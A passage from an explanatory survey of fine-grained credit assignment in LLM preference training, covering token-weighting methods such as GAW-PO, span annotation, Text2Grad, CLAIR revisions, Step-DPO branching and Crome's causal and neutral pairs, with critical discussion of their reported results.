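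GAW-PO uses the direction of the gradient as well. Dutulescu and colleagues wanted to avoid penalising parts of a rejected response that are also useful for writing the chosen one. This is the gradient entanglement described earlier, measured one token at a time. The method works out the weights before training starts:

1. For each token in the rejected response, calculate the gradient of its log-probability.
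2. Take the dot product of this gradient with the gradient of the chosen response from the same pair. Do the same with the average gradient of all the chosen responses in the dataset.
3. Keep the larger of the two results as the token's score, sₜ.
4. Convert the score into a weight, where m is the largest absolute score in that rejected response:

vₜ = sigmoid(−sₜ / m)

A positive score means that making the rejected token less likely would also tend to make chosen text less likely, so the token gets a smaller penalty. The weight is 0.27 if sₜ = m, 0.5 if sₜ = 0 and 0.73 if sₜ = −m. Chosen tokens keep a weight of 1. The formula can't produce a weight above 0.73 for a rejected token, although Dutulescu and colleagues describe the weights of conflicting tokens as close to 1. Even the worst rejected token therefore has a smaller weight than under DPO, and no rejected token can have more than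 2.7 times the weight of another.

The gradient of a model with seven billion parameters has seven billion entries, so the team used a smaller set of about 160 million numbers that captures the main directions in the model's weights. They also rescaled the gradients of the chosen tokens, because tokens that the model already predicts confidently would otherwise contribute almost nothing. Calculating the token weights took about 63 hours of GPU time, compared with 40 for a full training run, but the token weights can be reused.

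In the tricycle answers, raising the probability of the wrong 2 lowers the probability of the 3 in the chosen answer, and vice versa. Their gradients should therefore partly oppose each other, so the wrong 2 should get a high weight. The correct 2 at the start has the same gradient in both answers and should get a low weight. GAW-PO can therefore give different weights to two identical tokens that AAO would weight the same.

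"Making" is still a problem because it competes with "so" much as 2 competes with 3. The gradient shows whether a token conflicts with the chosen text, even if the rater didn't care about that part of the text. In the Moon pair, the ordinary sentence naming the crew could get a high penalty just because the chosen answer used a list.

### How much GAW-PO improved training

Dutulescu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 3 7B on about 209,000 English preference pairs. They tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. The learning rate in the table sets the size of each training step.

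| Method | Average score | Learning rate (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.86 | – |
| AAO | 40.52 | 2 |
| TI-DPO | 40.91 | 5 |
| DPO | 41.02 | 2 |
| TIS-DPO | 41.34 | 2 |
| GAW-PO | 41.99 | 10 |

GAW-PO beat DPO by 0.97 points on average and had the highest score of any method on eight benchmarks. Two benchmarks, BBH for reasoning and LiveCodeBench for programming, accounted for nearly three-quarters of the net gain over DPO. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GAW-PO scored 3.5 points lower than DPO.

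GAW-PO's learning rate was five times DPO's, so the gain may not come from the weights. The team also tested both methods at the higher learning rate while varying β, and found that they behaved similarly at the larger values of β, including the 0.1 used for the table. This suggests that much of the 0.97-point gain came from the learning rate.

The methods differed much more at small values of β. With DPO's plain sums, a margin of 2 requires a difference of 20 between the two responses' log-probability changes when β is 0.1, but 1,000 when β is 0.002. A small β therefore lets training push the probabilities much further. DPO did best at a β of around 0.02 and got sharply worse below that, losing almost all of its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as β fell, and its best average, 47.82 at a β of 0.002, was higher than DPO's best.

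GAW-PO's weights average 0.489, so some of this stability could come from penalising rejected responses less overall. To check, the team trained one model with a weight of 0.489 on every rejected token and another with random weights between 0 and 1. They also tried replacing the average gradient of all chosen responses with separate averages for two groups of similar responses.

| Weights on rejected tokens, at β = 0.002 | Average score | HumanEval+ (coding) |
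|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.82 | 75.35 |
| GAW-PO with two group averages | 46.60 | 63.01 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.73 | 62.40 |
| Random | 44.46 | 53.88 |

A constant weight, which amounts to *DPO-Shift* and uses no information about individual tokens, was enough to prevent the collapse. Most of GAW-PO's advantage over DPO at this β therefore comes from a weaker penalty, as Dutulescu and colleagues partly acknowledge.

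The remaining 2.09 points are the best evidence that it matters which tokens get which weights. But HumanEval+ contributes more than half of them, and the score on that benchmark also dropped by 12 points when the team made the small change to two group averages. With four groups it was back at 75.63. A score that varies this much is weak support for any particular set of weights. The random weights also varied over a wider range than GAW-PO's, so shuffling GAW-PO's weights among the tokens of each response would have been a fairer test.

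### What would show that a weight is right

Better benchmark scores can show that a set of weights is useful in training, but not that the heavily weighted tokens are the ones the rater cared about. The constant weight of 0.489 improved training at a small β even though it treats every token the same.

The evidence that weights fall on the right tokens is usually a few colour-coded examples. Liu and colleagues show one pair of answers to a question about using hacked customer data, with high weights on safety-related words in the good answer and on dangerous suggestions in the bad one. They acknowledge that the weights are noisy. Jiang and colleagues show the token scores for a pair of answers about sorting five numbers.

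Dutulescu and colleagues give three examples. In the most persuasive, a list of chemical compounds, GAW-PO gives "acid" a low weight where it is correct and a high weight where it is wrong. But they chose the examples and identified the errors themselves. *T-REG* (2024), which estimates token rewards by giving a model opposite instructions, acknowledges that its evidence for those rewards is also only qualitative and calls for datasets that would measure their accuracy.

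Lai and colleagues come closest to a numerical test. The ConfPO method trains only on tokens to which the policy gives a below-average probability. They compared those tokens with the ones that differed between the two responses in their edited pairs. The overlap had an F1 score of 0.63, where 1 means that two sets match exactly and 0 means that they share nothing. Randomly chosen sets of the same size scored 0.59, so low confidence was only slightly better than chance at finding the edits. The policy had predicted many of the edited tokens confidently, and a tenth of the edited tokens had a probability of at least 93%.

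That test treated the edits as the right answer, but an edit can include words that no rater would object to. In a separate analysis, Lai and colleagues asked GPT-4o to mark the smallest part of each reply that went along with the child. It marked 43% of the text on average, so the fault often extended beyond a word or two, even in very short replies written for this purpose. They did not compare these marks with TD-DPO's weights.

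In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) have a GPT-4 model score every sentence for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, and use the scores as weights. They avoid inferring weights from edits or confidence, which they consider noisy and hard to interpret. A developer can read GPT-4's scores and dispute them, but the scores reflect what GPT-4 values in a sentence, which may differ from what decided the rater's choice.

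*Text2Grad* (2025) does use human feedback on spans, but for training, not to check estimated weights. Training on this feedback worked less well than training on spans from a model's written critiques. Within each span, giving more weight to nouns and verbs or to the earliest tokens, both plausible guesses about which words matter, also worked less well than weighting all tokens equally.

No published study seems to have compared the weights from these methods with spans marked by human raters. Researchers could ask raters to mark the words that decided their choice, then check whether those words had higher weights than the rest of the text. Raters can be wrong about their own reasons, so a stronger test would also change the text. For the tricycle question, researchers could make two copies of the rejected answer, one with only the arithmetic corrected and one with only "making" replaced.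 If raters' choices changed only when the arithmetic was corrected, the weight should be on the arithmetic.

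## Asking annotators to mark the words they mean

Developers can ask annotators where a response is good or bad, rather than estimate token weights from a preference label alone. An annotator marks a span, a continuous stretch of text in the response, and usually picks a reason from a list. In the tricycle answer, someone could highlight the second 2 and tick "factual error". The training method then has to convert that mark into a training signal for particular tokens and handle the text that nobody marked.

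### Separate rewards for separate faults

Wu and colleagues built an early system of this kind in 2023. A small language model answered questions using Wikipedia passages, and 15 crowdworkers marked three kinds of fault in its answers. Two workers each marked the same 300 answers, so the team could check how often they agreed.

| Fault | Unit that gets the reward | Agreement between two workers |
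|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Sub-sentence (split at commas and semicolons) | 83% |
| False or unverifiable statement | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

Agreement on exactly where a fault began and ended was low, so the team trained its reward models on larger units, counting a sub-sentence or sentence as faulty if a mark overlapped it. Workers agreed 85% of the time on missing information, but chance could account for much of that. Three-quarters of the answers were incomplete, and two workers who each guessed "incomplete" at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time.

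Each type of fault had its own reward model. The first two models gave every unit +1 or −1, and the third gave the whole answer a score. The team multiplied these by weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness, and added each reward at the last token of its unit. The Moon sentence with "1968" would get 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for facts, a total of −0.2. With "1969", it would get 0.8. The penalty applies to the sentence containing the error, but doesn't mark the year as the wrong part.

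People then compared the system's answers to 200 questions with those of a model trained by ordinary RLHF on the same workers' preferences. The new system's answer was more complete in 39 cases and less complete in 19. The new system also made fewer factual errors and included less irrelevant text. On overall quality, people preferred the new system 61 times and ordinary RLHF 49 times, with 90 ties. A gap that small could easily be chance.

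The marks show where the faults are, but the developers still have to choose how much each of the three rewards counts. When the team removed the relevance reward, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 words because the model copied long stretches of the passages. When they removed the factual reward instead, answers shrank to 78 words and contained more made-up facts.

### The same reward in a different place

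Those gains could come from better information about faults or from putting the reward in the right place. Another of Wu and colleagues' experiments comes closer to testing placement alone. They trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using a classifier that scores toxicity from 0 to 1. One version gave a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the full text. The other gave a reward after every sentence:

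reward for a sentence = toxicity before it − toxicity after it

Suppose the toxicity score starts at 0.1, stays there after the first sentence, jumps to 0.7 after the second and falls to 0.6 after the third. The rewards are 0, −0.6 and +0.1, which add up to −0.5, the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity. The total therefore differs from the single reward only by a constant, as with potential shaping, and both versions favour the same texts.

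The sentence rewards still worked better. The most toxic of four continuations for each prompt had an average toxicity score of 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards. The placement of the rewards may not explain the whole difference, because the team tuned the two versions separately and ended up giving the single-reward version a penalty three times as strong for moving away from the starting model. The texts were also at most 48 tokens long, so the experiment provides little evidence about long responses.

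### Training directly on marked errors

Professional translators already mark text on a large scale. At a yearly machine translation competition, they mark every error in the top systems' output and record its type and severity. The scoring deducts 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor errors, and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024) introduced Training with Annotations (TWA), which trains a translation model on these marks without a reward model.

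TWA handles three kinds of text differently:

1. It makes a marked span less likely, wherever the span is.
2. It treats unmarked text before the first error as a good example and makes it more likely.
3. It ignores unmarked text after the first error.

The last rule matters because text after a mistake may be correct only given that mistake. In "2 × 2 = 4, making 4 wheels", the first 4 is the correct product of the wrong numbers. Rewarding it would train the model to continue from an error, while penalising it would discourage correct arithmetic. DPO can't leave such tokens out, because every token after the divergence point contributes to the margin.

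For marked text, TWA uses an unlikelihood loss on the span as a whole. If P is the probability of the entire span, the product of its tokens' probabilities, the loss is

loss = −log(1 − P)

The loss falls when any token in the span becomes less likely, so the annotator doesn't have to find the exact word. Suppose the annotator marks "July 1968", where only the year is wrong, and the model gives "July" a probability of 99% and "1968" a probability of 30%. The loss pushes down the model's raw score for each token in proportion to 1 minus that token's probability, so "1968" gets 70 times the push that "July" does. This works well when the model gives the wrong token a low probability. If "1968" had the high probability and "July" the low one, most of the push would go to "July", which is correct.

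In English–German and Chinese–English translation, TWA outperformed DPO trained on pairs built from the same annotations. Translation suits the method because an annotator can check each phrase against the source text. Annotators comparing chatbot answers often have no similar standard to check against.

### Liked and disliked passages

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) applied marking to preferences. They used GPT-4.1 to write demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, and Llama 3.1 8B to write two answers to each. In a pilot study, three annotators explained in their own words why they liked or disliked parts of 100 answers. The team sorted these explanations into 20 reasons for liking a span and 19 for disliking one, such as "It's too wordy" and "It misrepresents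 what the source actually says".

Four new annotators then saw the answers in pairs. They marked spans in both, ticked reasons for each mark, and finally chose the better answer. The dataset covers 277 responses, with 145 liked spans and 1,303 disliked ones, or about one liked span for every two responses and 4.7 disliked spans per response.

The marks were long, averaging roughly 79 words each, for a total of about 115,000 highlighted words. The instructions asked annotators to highlight whatever would let another person check the point as quickly as possible, and they usually marked a passage of several sentences. A mark that long narrows down where a fault is, but a smaller credit assignment problem remains because it doesn't show which words in the passage are at fault.

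Marking added little time. Annotators averaged 419 seconds per pair when they only chose the better answer and 455 seconds, or 9% more, with the full procedure. Most of the work in both cases was reading the question and two long answers. Wu and colleagues similarly found that marking and comparing each took about six minutes per question. But in that time a worker either marked one answer and wrote a corrected version of it, or compared four answers, which produced six preference pairs.

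All four annotators also judged a shared set of 100 items. Their agreement on which answer was better was moderate, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible.

### Rewriting one passage at a time

CH-Wang and colleagues used the marks to guide rewrites rather than turning them into token rewards. They gave Llama its original answer, one annotator's marks and reasons, and the source document, and told it to fix the disliked spans one at a time from left to right. An answer with four disliked spans becomes a chain of five versions, with a single edit between each version and the next. The model could change words outside the span if the fix required it. A program compared successive versions and rejected chains in which any step changed several places.

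In one example, a user asked what a restaurant review revealed about the customer's expectations. One sentence in the original answer said that the customer expected a generous amount of toppings on the nachos. The rewritten version explained at length why an uneven spread of toppings spoils the dish. The edit added depth but also made the passage much longer, so even a targeted rewrite can introduce an incidental difference.

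Every two consecutive versions form a preference pair, with the later version as the chosen response. The team trained Llama on these pairs and on several alternatives, then had people and an LLM compare the trained models' answers. The table gives the results as Elo scores, the ratings used in chess.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo from people | Elo from LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
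| Imitation of the final rewrites | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Plain pairs: two original answers and the annotator's choice | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original answer and its first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original answer and its final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, cut down to match | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The 169-point lead of stepwise edits over plain pairs means people should prefer the stepwise model's answer about 73% of the time. But people made only 263 comparisons, spread over seven models and 40 prompts, and the 95% interval for that lead runs from 4 to 247 points, or preference rates of 51% to 81%. The LLM judge made 2,898 comparisons, and its interval is 207 to 291 points, so there is little doubt that it prefers the stepwise model's answers.

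The 22-point lead over full rewrites could be due to chance, since the interval runs from 52 points behind to 155 points ahead. The LLM judge's interval also includes zero. There is therefore no good evidence that splitting a rewrite into steps works better than pairing the original answer with the finished version.

Stepwise edits also turn one annotated pair of answers into 10.4 training pairs on average, including the annotator's own choice, so CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their procedure is more than nine times as fast per pair. They also caution against simply counting pairs, and using all 1,303 edits instead of 277 added only 14 points. Variety seems to have mattered more. With the same number of pairs, a model trained on edits from whole chains scored 95 points higher than one trained on first edits alone according to people, and 167 points higher according to the LLM judge.

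### What the comparison with plain pairs leaves open

The models in the table had different starting points. Before training on any kind of edit, the team trained Llama to imitate the final rewrites. Training on plain pairs began with the original Llama, since a dataset of plain pairs would contain no rewrites. Imitation alone did not improve the answers (it scored 1377), so the models trained on edits had no visible head start in quality. Imitation may still have made the later training more effective, because the model had already learned to write text like the chosen responses.

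The losses differed too, because the team tried four with each kind of data and kept whichever did best on separate validation data. This was DPO for plain pairs and a variant called APO-down for every kind of edit. Training on stepwise edits with DPO could collapse, which fits the likelihood displacement that other researchers have seen with nearly identical pairs. Developers who use edits made from annotators' marks in their usual DPO training could therefore end up with a worse model than they started with.

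The experiment shows that marks followed by rewriting gave better training data than choices between two answers, but not that the gain came from marking the right passages. Llama might also have improved its answers if the team had simply told it to revise them, or had marked passages at random, and the experiment tested neither.

The method also left out the annotators' choices, rather than using the marks to explain them, and built new pairs in which the developers know what changed. That may be better for training, but it doesn't reveal why an annotator preferred one original answer to the other.

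### From written criticism to token rewards

*Text2Grad* starts from written criticism instead of highlighting. GPT-4o reasons about a response, writes a short critique, and quotes the phrases it praises or faults. Each token in a praised phrase gets a reward of +1, each token in a faulted phrase gets −1, and all other tokens get 0. For the rejected Moon answer, if GPT-4o criticized only the year, "1968" would get −1 and the list of astronauts would get 0.

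The developers train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write the same kind of critique as GPT-4o and quote the same kind of phrases. This reward model, rather than GPT-4o, then marks each response the policy writes during training, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, uses the token rewards. The extra step made training only 9–11% slower than PPO with a single reward per response.

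| Task and measure | Ordinary PPO | *Text2Grad* without reasoning | *Text2Grad* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: overlap with human summaries (ROUGE-L) | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Programs: correct on the first try | 62.5% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
| General questions: AlpacaEval win rate | 32.4% | 28.6% | 34.7% |

In the middle column, GPT-4o marked phrases without first reasoning and writing a critique. This version did worse than ordinary PPO on programs and general questions, so rewarding specific words can be worse than giving the whole response a single score if the marks are badly placed.

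The reward model's marks also often differed from GPT-4o's. For programs, GPT-4o had also marked 84% of the tokens that the reward model marked as poor, and the reward model found 71% of GPT-4o's poor tokens. For general questions, the figures were 46% and 22%. Agreement may be higher for programs because a bug usually has a definite location, while a weak explanation may not.

For summaries and general questions, PPO's reward model learned from the datasets' existing preferences, while *Text2Grad* also used GPT-4o's detailed feedback. Some of *Text2Grad*'s gain over PPO may come from this extra information rather than from attaching it to particular words. The source of the marks made little difference for summaries, where human feedback mapped to spans scored 0.286, close to the 0.291 with GPT-4o's feedback and still well above PPO.

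### Why annotators mark different words

Annotators who mark different spans may be noticing different real strengths and faults, so combining their marks identifies more of them. But annotators may also choose spans partly arbitrarily. Some of the marks would then be noise that training will use as if they were accurate.

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure it. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) explains that an ordinary kappa doesn't work for spans, because it requires a fixed list of items to label and annotators choose their own spans. Researchers usually measure overlap with an F1 score instead. In *MisSpans* (2026), annotators marking false statements in fake news mostly chose the same misinformation but often disagreed about where it began and ended. Exact agreement is an especially harsh test for CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators,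 whose marks averaged 79 words.

Even careful annotators overlap only modestly in the words they mark. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports a highest F1 score of 0.51 between human annotators, with less agreement on minor errors than on major ones. In nearly perfect translations, annotators often disagreed about whether a small imperfection was an error.

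CH-Wang and colleagues favour the first explanation. They hadn't asked their annotators to mark everything, so one who left a passage unmarked might still agree with a colleague's mark on it. They didn't test this, but Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) ran a suitable experiment with professional translators in *MQM Re-Annotation*. Each translator reviewed an earlier set of marks without knowing whether it was their own or a colleague's. They could keep, change or delete marks and add new ones.

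| What the translators did, as a share of the earlier marks | Own marks | A colleague's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81–83% | 62–67% |
| Changed | 6–8% | 12–13% |
| Deleted | 10–11% | 21–25% |
| Added | 30–41% | 55–59% |

The translators kept nearly two-thirds of their colleagues' marks, although independent sets of marks had an overlap of only 0.31 to 0.35. Much of the disagreement therefore came from errors that one person had missed but would accept when shown. The translators also missed many errors by their own standards, since they added 30–41% more marks when they looked at their own work again.

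People may also accept a mark just because it is already there. To check, Riley and colleagues marked random one- or two-word spans as major errors, choosing only words that none of the three original annotators had marked. Translators kept 13% of these fake marks in Chinese–English texts and 25% in English–German ones. A few people accounted for much of this, including one who kept 79%. Translators kept real marks far more often than fake ones, so most of the real marks can't have been arbitrary, though a mark on a random word is easier to reject than a plausible but mistaken one. *Text2Grad* reports that people accepted 82–94% of its reward model's critiques and marks, but without fake marks for comparison it's hard to know how much of that was deference.

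The two sides still disagreed after reviewing earlier marks, and their overlap rose only to between 0.36 and 0.39. The translators also deleted about a tenth of their own marks.

For translation, both explanations are partly right, and missed errors seem to matter more than arbitrary marks. Preferences are a harder case because a translator can defend a mark by pointing to the source text, while an annotator who dislikes a passage in a chatbot answer may have nothing comparable to point to. Even when everyone accepts a mark, the marked words may not have decided the choice, since people can make up reasons afterwards.

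Errors that annotators miss affect training methods differently. Wu and colleagues' reward models learn that unmarked text has no fault, and TWA makes unmarked text before the first marked error more likely, so both will reward some missed errors. *Text2Grad* gives unmarked tokens a reward of 0, which is safer when marks are incomplete. Developers who use the other two methods have a stronger reason to pay for a second check of the marks.

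### What a mark cannot express

Annotators can't highlight what a response leaves out, such as the crew's names in an answer about the Moon landing. Yet omissions are common, and they matter to raters. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) tested a simpler way of marking translations and found that the number of omissions correlated with the overall score at −0.45, almost as strongly as the number of major errors (−0.52) and more strongly than the number of minor errors (−0.20). The translators in that study could report an omission by marking an extra word, "[MISSING]".

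That workaround records the omission but doesn't identify a token for a training method to adjust. Wu and colleagues instead scored completeness for the whole answer and had workers mark the sentences in the source passages that the answer should have used. This describes the fault accurately, but the model still receives the reward at the end of the answer, as in ordinary RLHF.

A method that requires marked spans can penalize the wrong words. In one of *Text2Grad*'s examples, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection, but the phrases marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor". Penalizing those phrases makes the policy less likely to mention two things that were in the summary, and does nothing directly to make it mention the fear. In another example, a program fails to check two ways of joining a pair of strings, and the critique marks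 the loop where the checks belonged. That mark is useful because a missing step in a program has a natural location.

Structural faults are also hard to pin to particular words. If an answer makes the same point in its second and fifth paragraphs, deleting either one would fix it, so one annotator may mark the second and another the fifth even though they agree about the fault. If two sentences contradict each other, the annotator should mark the false one, but can only guess if they don't know which it is. Poor order, uneven detail and excessive length are faults of the whole response. CH-Wang and colleagues allowed for this by also asking what annotators liked and disliked about each answer as a whole. Their rewriting step can also handle some omissions, because the model can insert text that the annotator found missing.

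Marks alone also can't show which span decided the choice. An annotator comparing the two Moon answers could sincerely mark both the wrong year in B and the neat list in A, and a typical response has nearly five disliked spans.

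## Building pairs that differ in one chosen respect

If developers write the pair themselves, they can avoid much of the guesswork about why one answer was preferred. Suppose they copy the correct Moon answer, change 1969 to 1968 in the copy, and label the original as better. Both answers contain the list, so the date is the only plausible reason for the label.

Writing thousands of such pairs by hand would be slow, so developers have language models do it. A model can make small edits to a response, redo a solution from just before its first mistake, or make one quality of an answer better or worse.

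### Revising a response as little as possible

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of light revision called CLAIR. The policy writes a response, and a stronger model improves it. The original becomes the rejected response and the improved version becomes the chosen one. The team told the stronger model to act as a teacher and make a student's answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, while copying everything that needed no correction. They discarded revisions that changed the length too much.

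The policy was Llama 3 8B and the reviser was GPT-4 Turbo. The team compared CLAIR with three other datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. In the table, "shared tokens" means the number of distinct tokens that appear in both responses divided by the number that appear in either. Gains are in percentage points on two 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

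| Chosen response | Rejected response | Shared tokens | Gain, June version | Gain, August version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision (CLAIR) | Llama's response | 43% | 7.65 | 5.95 |
| Better of two Llama responses | The other one | 39% | 4.65 | 5.35 |
| Better of two responses from other models | The other one | 18% | 2.70 | 4.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own response | Llama's response | 24% | 2.45 | 5.05 |

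CLAIR came first on both versions, but its lead over ordinary pairs of Llama responses shrank from 3.0 points to 0.6. Each gain is also the best of 90 results, since the team tried five training losses and tested the model after each of 18 passes through the data. On AlpacaEval, the ordinary pairs did better than CLAIR.

The last row is a sharper test because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses there too. With the loss that worked best for CLAIR, those pairs made Llama worse on both versions, by 1.70 points on the June one, so a better writer on the chosen side was not enough to improve it. But revisions also stay closer to what Llama would write anyway, and the experiment doesn't separate that advantage from the benefit of fewer differences within each pair.

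The revisions shared only slightly more tokens with the originals than two independent Llama responses shared with each other, so the edits were not very small. In one example, Llama wrote that two of five restaurants in a table were in Paris, and the revision corrected this to three. It also added a percentage and a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, and dropped a closing question to the user. The reviser had three qualities to improve, so many of its pairs will differ in more than one respect.

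### Branching at the first mistake

A wrong solution to a maths problem often starts well. If developers reject the whole solution, DPO may also push down the correct steps before the mistake. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, built pairs that leave those steps out of the contrast:

1. The policy solves problems with known answers, numbering its steps, and the developers keep the solutions that end in a wrong answer.
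2. GPT-4 or a person checks each solution from the top until they find the first wrong step, which becomes the rejected response.
3. The policy continues several times from the correct steps before the mistake. The developers keep continuations that reach the right answer and take the first new step as the chosen response.

A wrong step can still lead to a right answer, so GPT-4 or a person may also check the chosen step. Training then uses the ordinary DPO loss and treats the correct earlier steps as part of the prompt. If a solution to the tricycle problem begins by stating that there are two tricycles, the chosen step is "2 × 3 = 6" and the rejected step is "2 × 2 = 4". The later conclusion that there are 4 wheels is not part of the pair, so training does not penalize it.

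Training on about 10,000 pairs raised a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model's score on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, from 61.7% to 64.7%. With 5,000 pairs, the model scored 64.1% using Step-DPO and 62.5% using DPO.

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, retested the method on smaller models and found less benefit. The table shows accuracy on MATH.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
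|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral 7B | 28.2% | 24.8% | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.6% | 23.4% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 51.7% | 51.7% | 52.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 53.9% | 20.0% | 54.9% | 55.4% |

Step-DPO avoided the collapse that DPO caused in some models, but it never added more than 1.2 points. On two other sets of problems, it lowered accuracy in five of eight comparisons.

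Full-Step-DPO goes back to pairs of complete solutions and weights every step using a process reward model, which scores individual steps. Its results cast some doubt on the idea that isolating the mistake is what matters. But the weights in a solution add up to one, and at the setting Xu and colleagues used, no step can weigh more than 1.65 times as much as another. The method therefore trains almost evenly on all the steps, with a much weaker push than DPO gives a long solution. The weaker push may explain why it avoided DPO's collapse. It also used up to 16 pairs per problem, so comparing it with Step-DPO doesn't isolate the effect of how the pairs were built.

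Later papers choose the branching point and the two steps in different ways. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) contrasts the best and worst next steps after the same earlier steps. *GPO* (2025) concentrates on critical steps, and its method beat DPO by 1.1 to 6.7 points on seven measures. Its theory covers pairs in which the preferred step has the higher advantage, which is how much a step raises the expected reward above what the policy would otherwise get from that point. Training on such pairs has the same solution as imitating each step with a weight of e^(advantage/β). At β = 0.1, a step with an advantage of 0.2 counts 7.4 times as much as one with an advantage of zero.

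*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) provides some direct evidence that the correct steps in failed solutions are worth protecting. In one experiment, a model continued from the correct opening steps of its own failed solutions. It solved eight questions this way that it had failed in 32 fresh attempts, and it solved one question only in the fresh attempts. The model may have had more attempts in total when continuing, which would have made it more likely to succeed.

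Branching also suits agents, which take many actions before anyone knows whether they have succeeded. In *BOUND* (2026), both continuations start from the same point in a search for information. Some pairs reject the agent's own faulty next action in favour of a correction. In others, the agent already has enough evidence, so the chosen continuation answers the question and the rejected one keeps searching. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes CausalFlow, which finds the step that caused a failure by intervening on steps rather than relying on a judge's opinion.

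Two steps from the same policy can still differ in wording and length, which is a problem if the right step regularly has a particular wording or length.

### Pairs that should have a winner and pairs that should tie

A reward model has to learn both what to reward and what to ignore. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced Crome, which adds a different kind of artificial pair to teach each.

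One approach divides an answer's attributes into causal ones, such as accuracy and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. It assumes that the true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes, and that this relationship would stay the same with other raters or writers, whereas the reward's correlations with spurious attributes might change. A language model names the causal attributes, and nobody has to list the spurious ones.

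In a causal pair, the language model improves or worsens one causal attribute of an answer and tries to leave the rest unchanged. The better version is labeled as preferred. For example, the Moon answer and its copy with the wrong year would form a causal pair.

In a neutral pair, two answers appear under an unrelated question and are labelled as a tie. Suppose the original Moon answers appear under a question about baking bread. Neither is relevant, so the date should earn nothing. If the reward model still gives *b* points for a list, the margin is *b*. The loss for a tie is

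loss = −½ log sigmoid(margin) − ½ log sigmoid(−margin)

The loss on these neutral pairs is lowest at a margin of 0, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 1.13 at a margin of 2 in either direction. Training therefore pushes *b* towards zero. A large reward model could instead keep this loss low by learning an interaction, so that lists raise the scores of relevant answers but not irrelevant ones. Neutral pairs of this kind can't rule that out.

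Srivastava and colleagues made the pairs from UltraFeedback with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and kept those that an ordinary reward model ranked wrongly or with low confidence. The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on Gemma 2 9B, averaged over three training runs. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers unrelated to the prompt. The benchmark reWordBench changes RewardBench items in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text.

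| Training | UltraFeedback (new pairs) | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

The gains were larger for a version of the reward model that reads both responses together, whose RewardBench score rose from 81.2% to 87.8%. Scores improved most on safety questions. The reward models in the table also improved on reasoning, but Crome scored about three points below RRM on RewardBench's harder chat questions.

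In best-of-N sampling with 32 responses per prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's selection 44.8% of the time and the ordinary reward model's 21.9% of the time. The rest were ties.

Causal and neutral pairs together worked better than causal pairs alone. In one kind of neutral pair, a language model rewrote the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content while keeping its own style. These pairs gave the best results on reWordBench. Pairs made by moving existing answers to an unrelated question did best on RewardBench, and they need no rewriting. Paraphrasing an answer and labelling the two versions as a tie also helped, but a paraphrase can change the content by accident.

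The quality of the editing model mattered too. With Gemini as the editor, the version that reads both responses together beat RRM by 5.3 points on RewardBench and 8.0 on reWordBench. With the weaker Gemma 3 27B, its lead fell to 2.6 and 3.2 points. Srivastava and colleagues emphasise that a lead remained, which suggests that the gains don't come only from Gemini's knowledge, though about half of the original lead depended on the stronger editor.

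They also proved that, in a simplified setting, the number of causal pairs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. Going from 100 spurious attributes to 10,000 would roughly double the number of pairs needed. The proof assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. The team acknowledges that real edits often break this assumption, because making an answer clearer may also change its length.

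### Searching for the reward model's own mistakes

Developers can also use the reward model's mistakes to decide which pairs to build. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduced REFORM, which searches for good responses with low scores and bad responses with high scores.

To find a good response with a low score, REFORM uses a policy that follows the preferences in the dataset. At each position, it searches the policy's most likely next tokens and picks one that leads to a low score while keeping the text fluent. To find a bad response with a high score, it uses a policy trained on swapped labels and searches for high scores instead.

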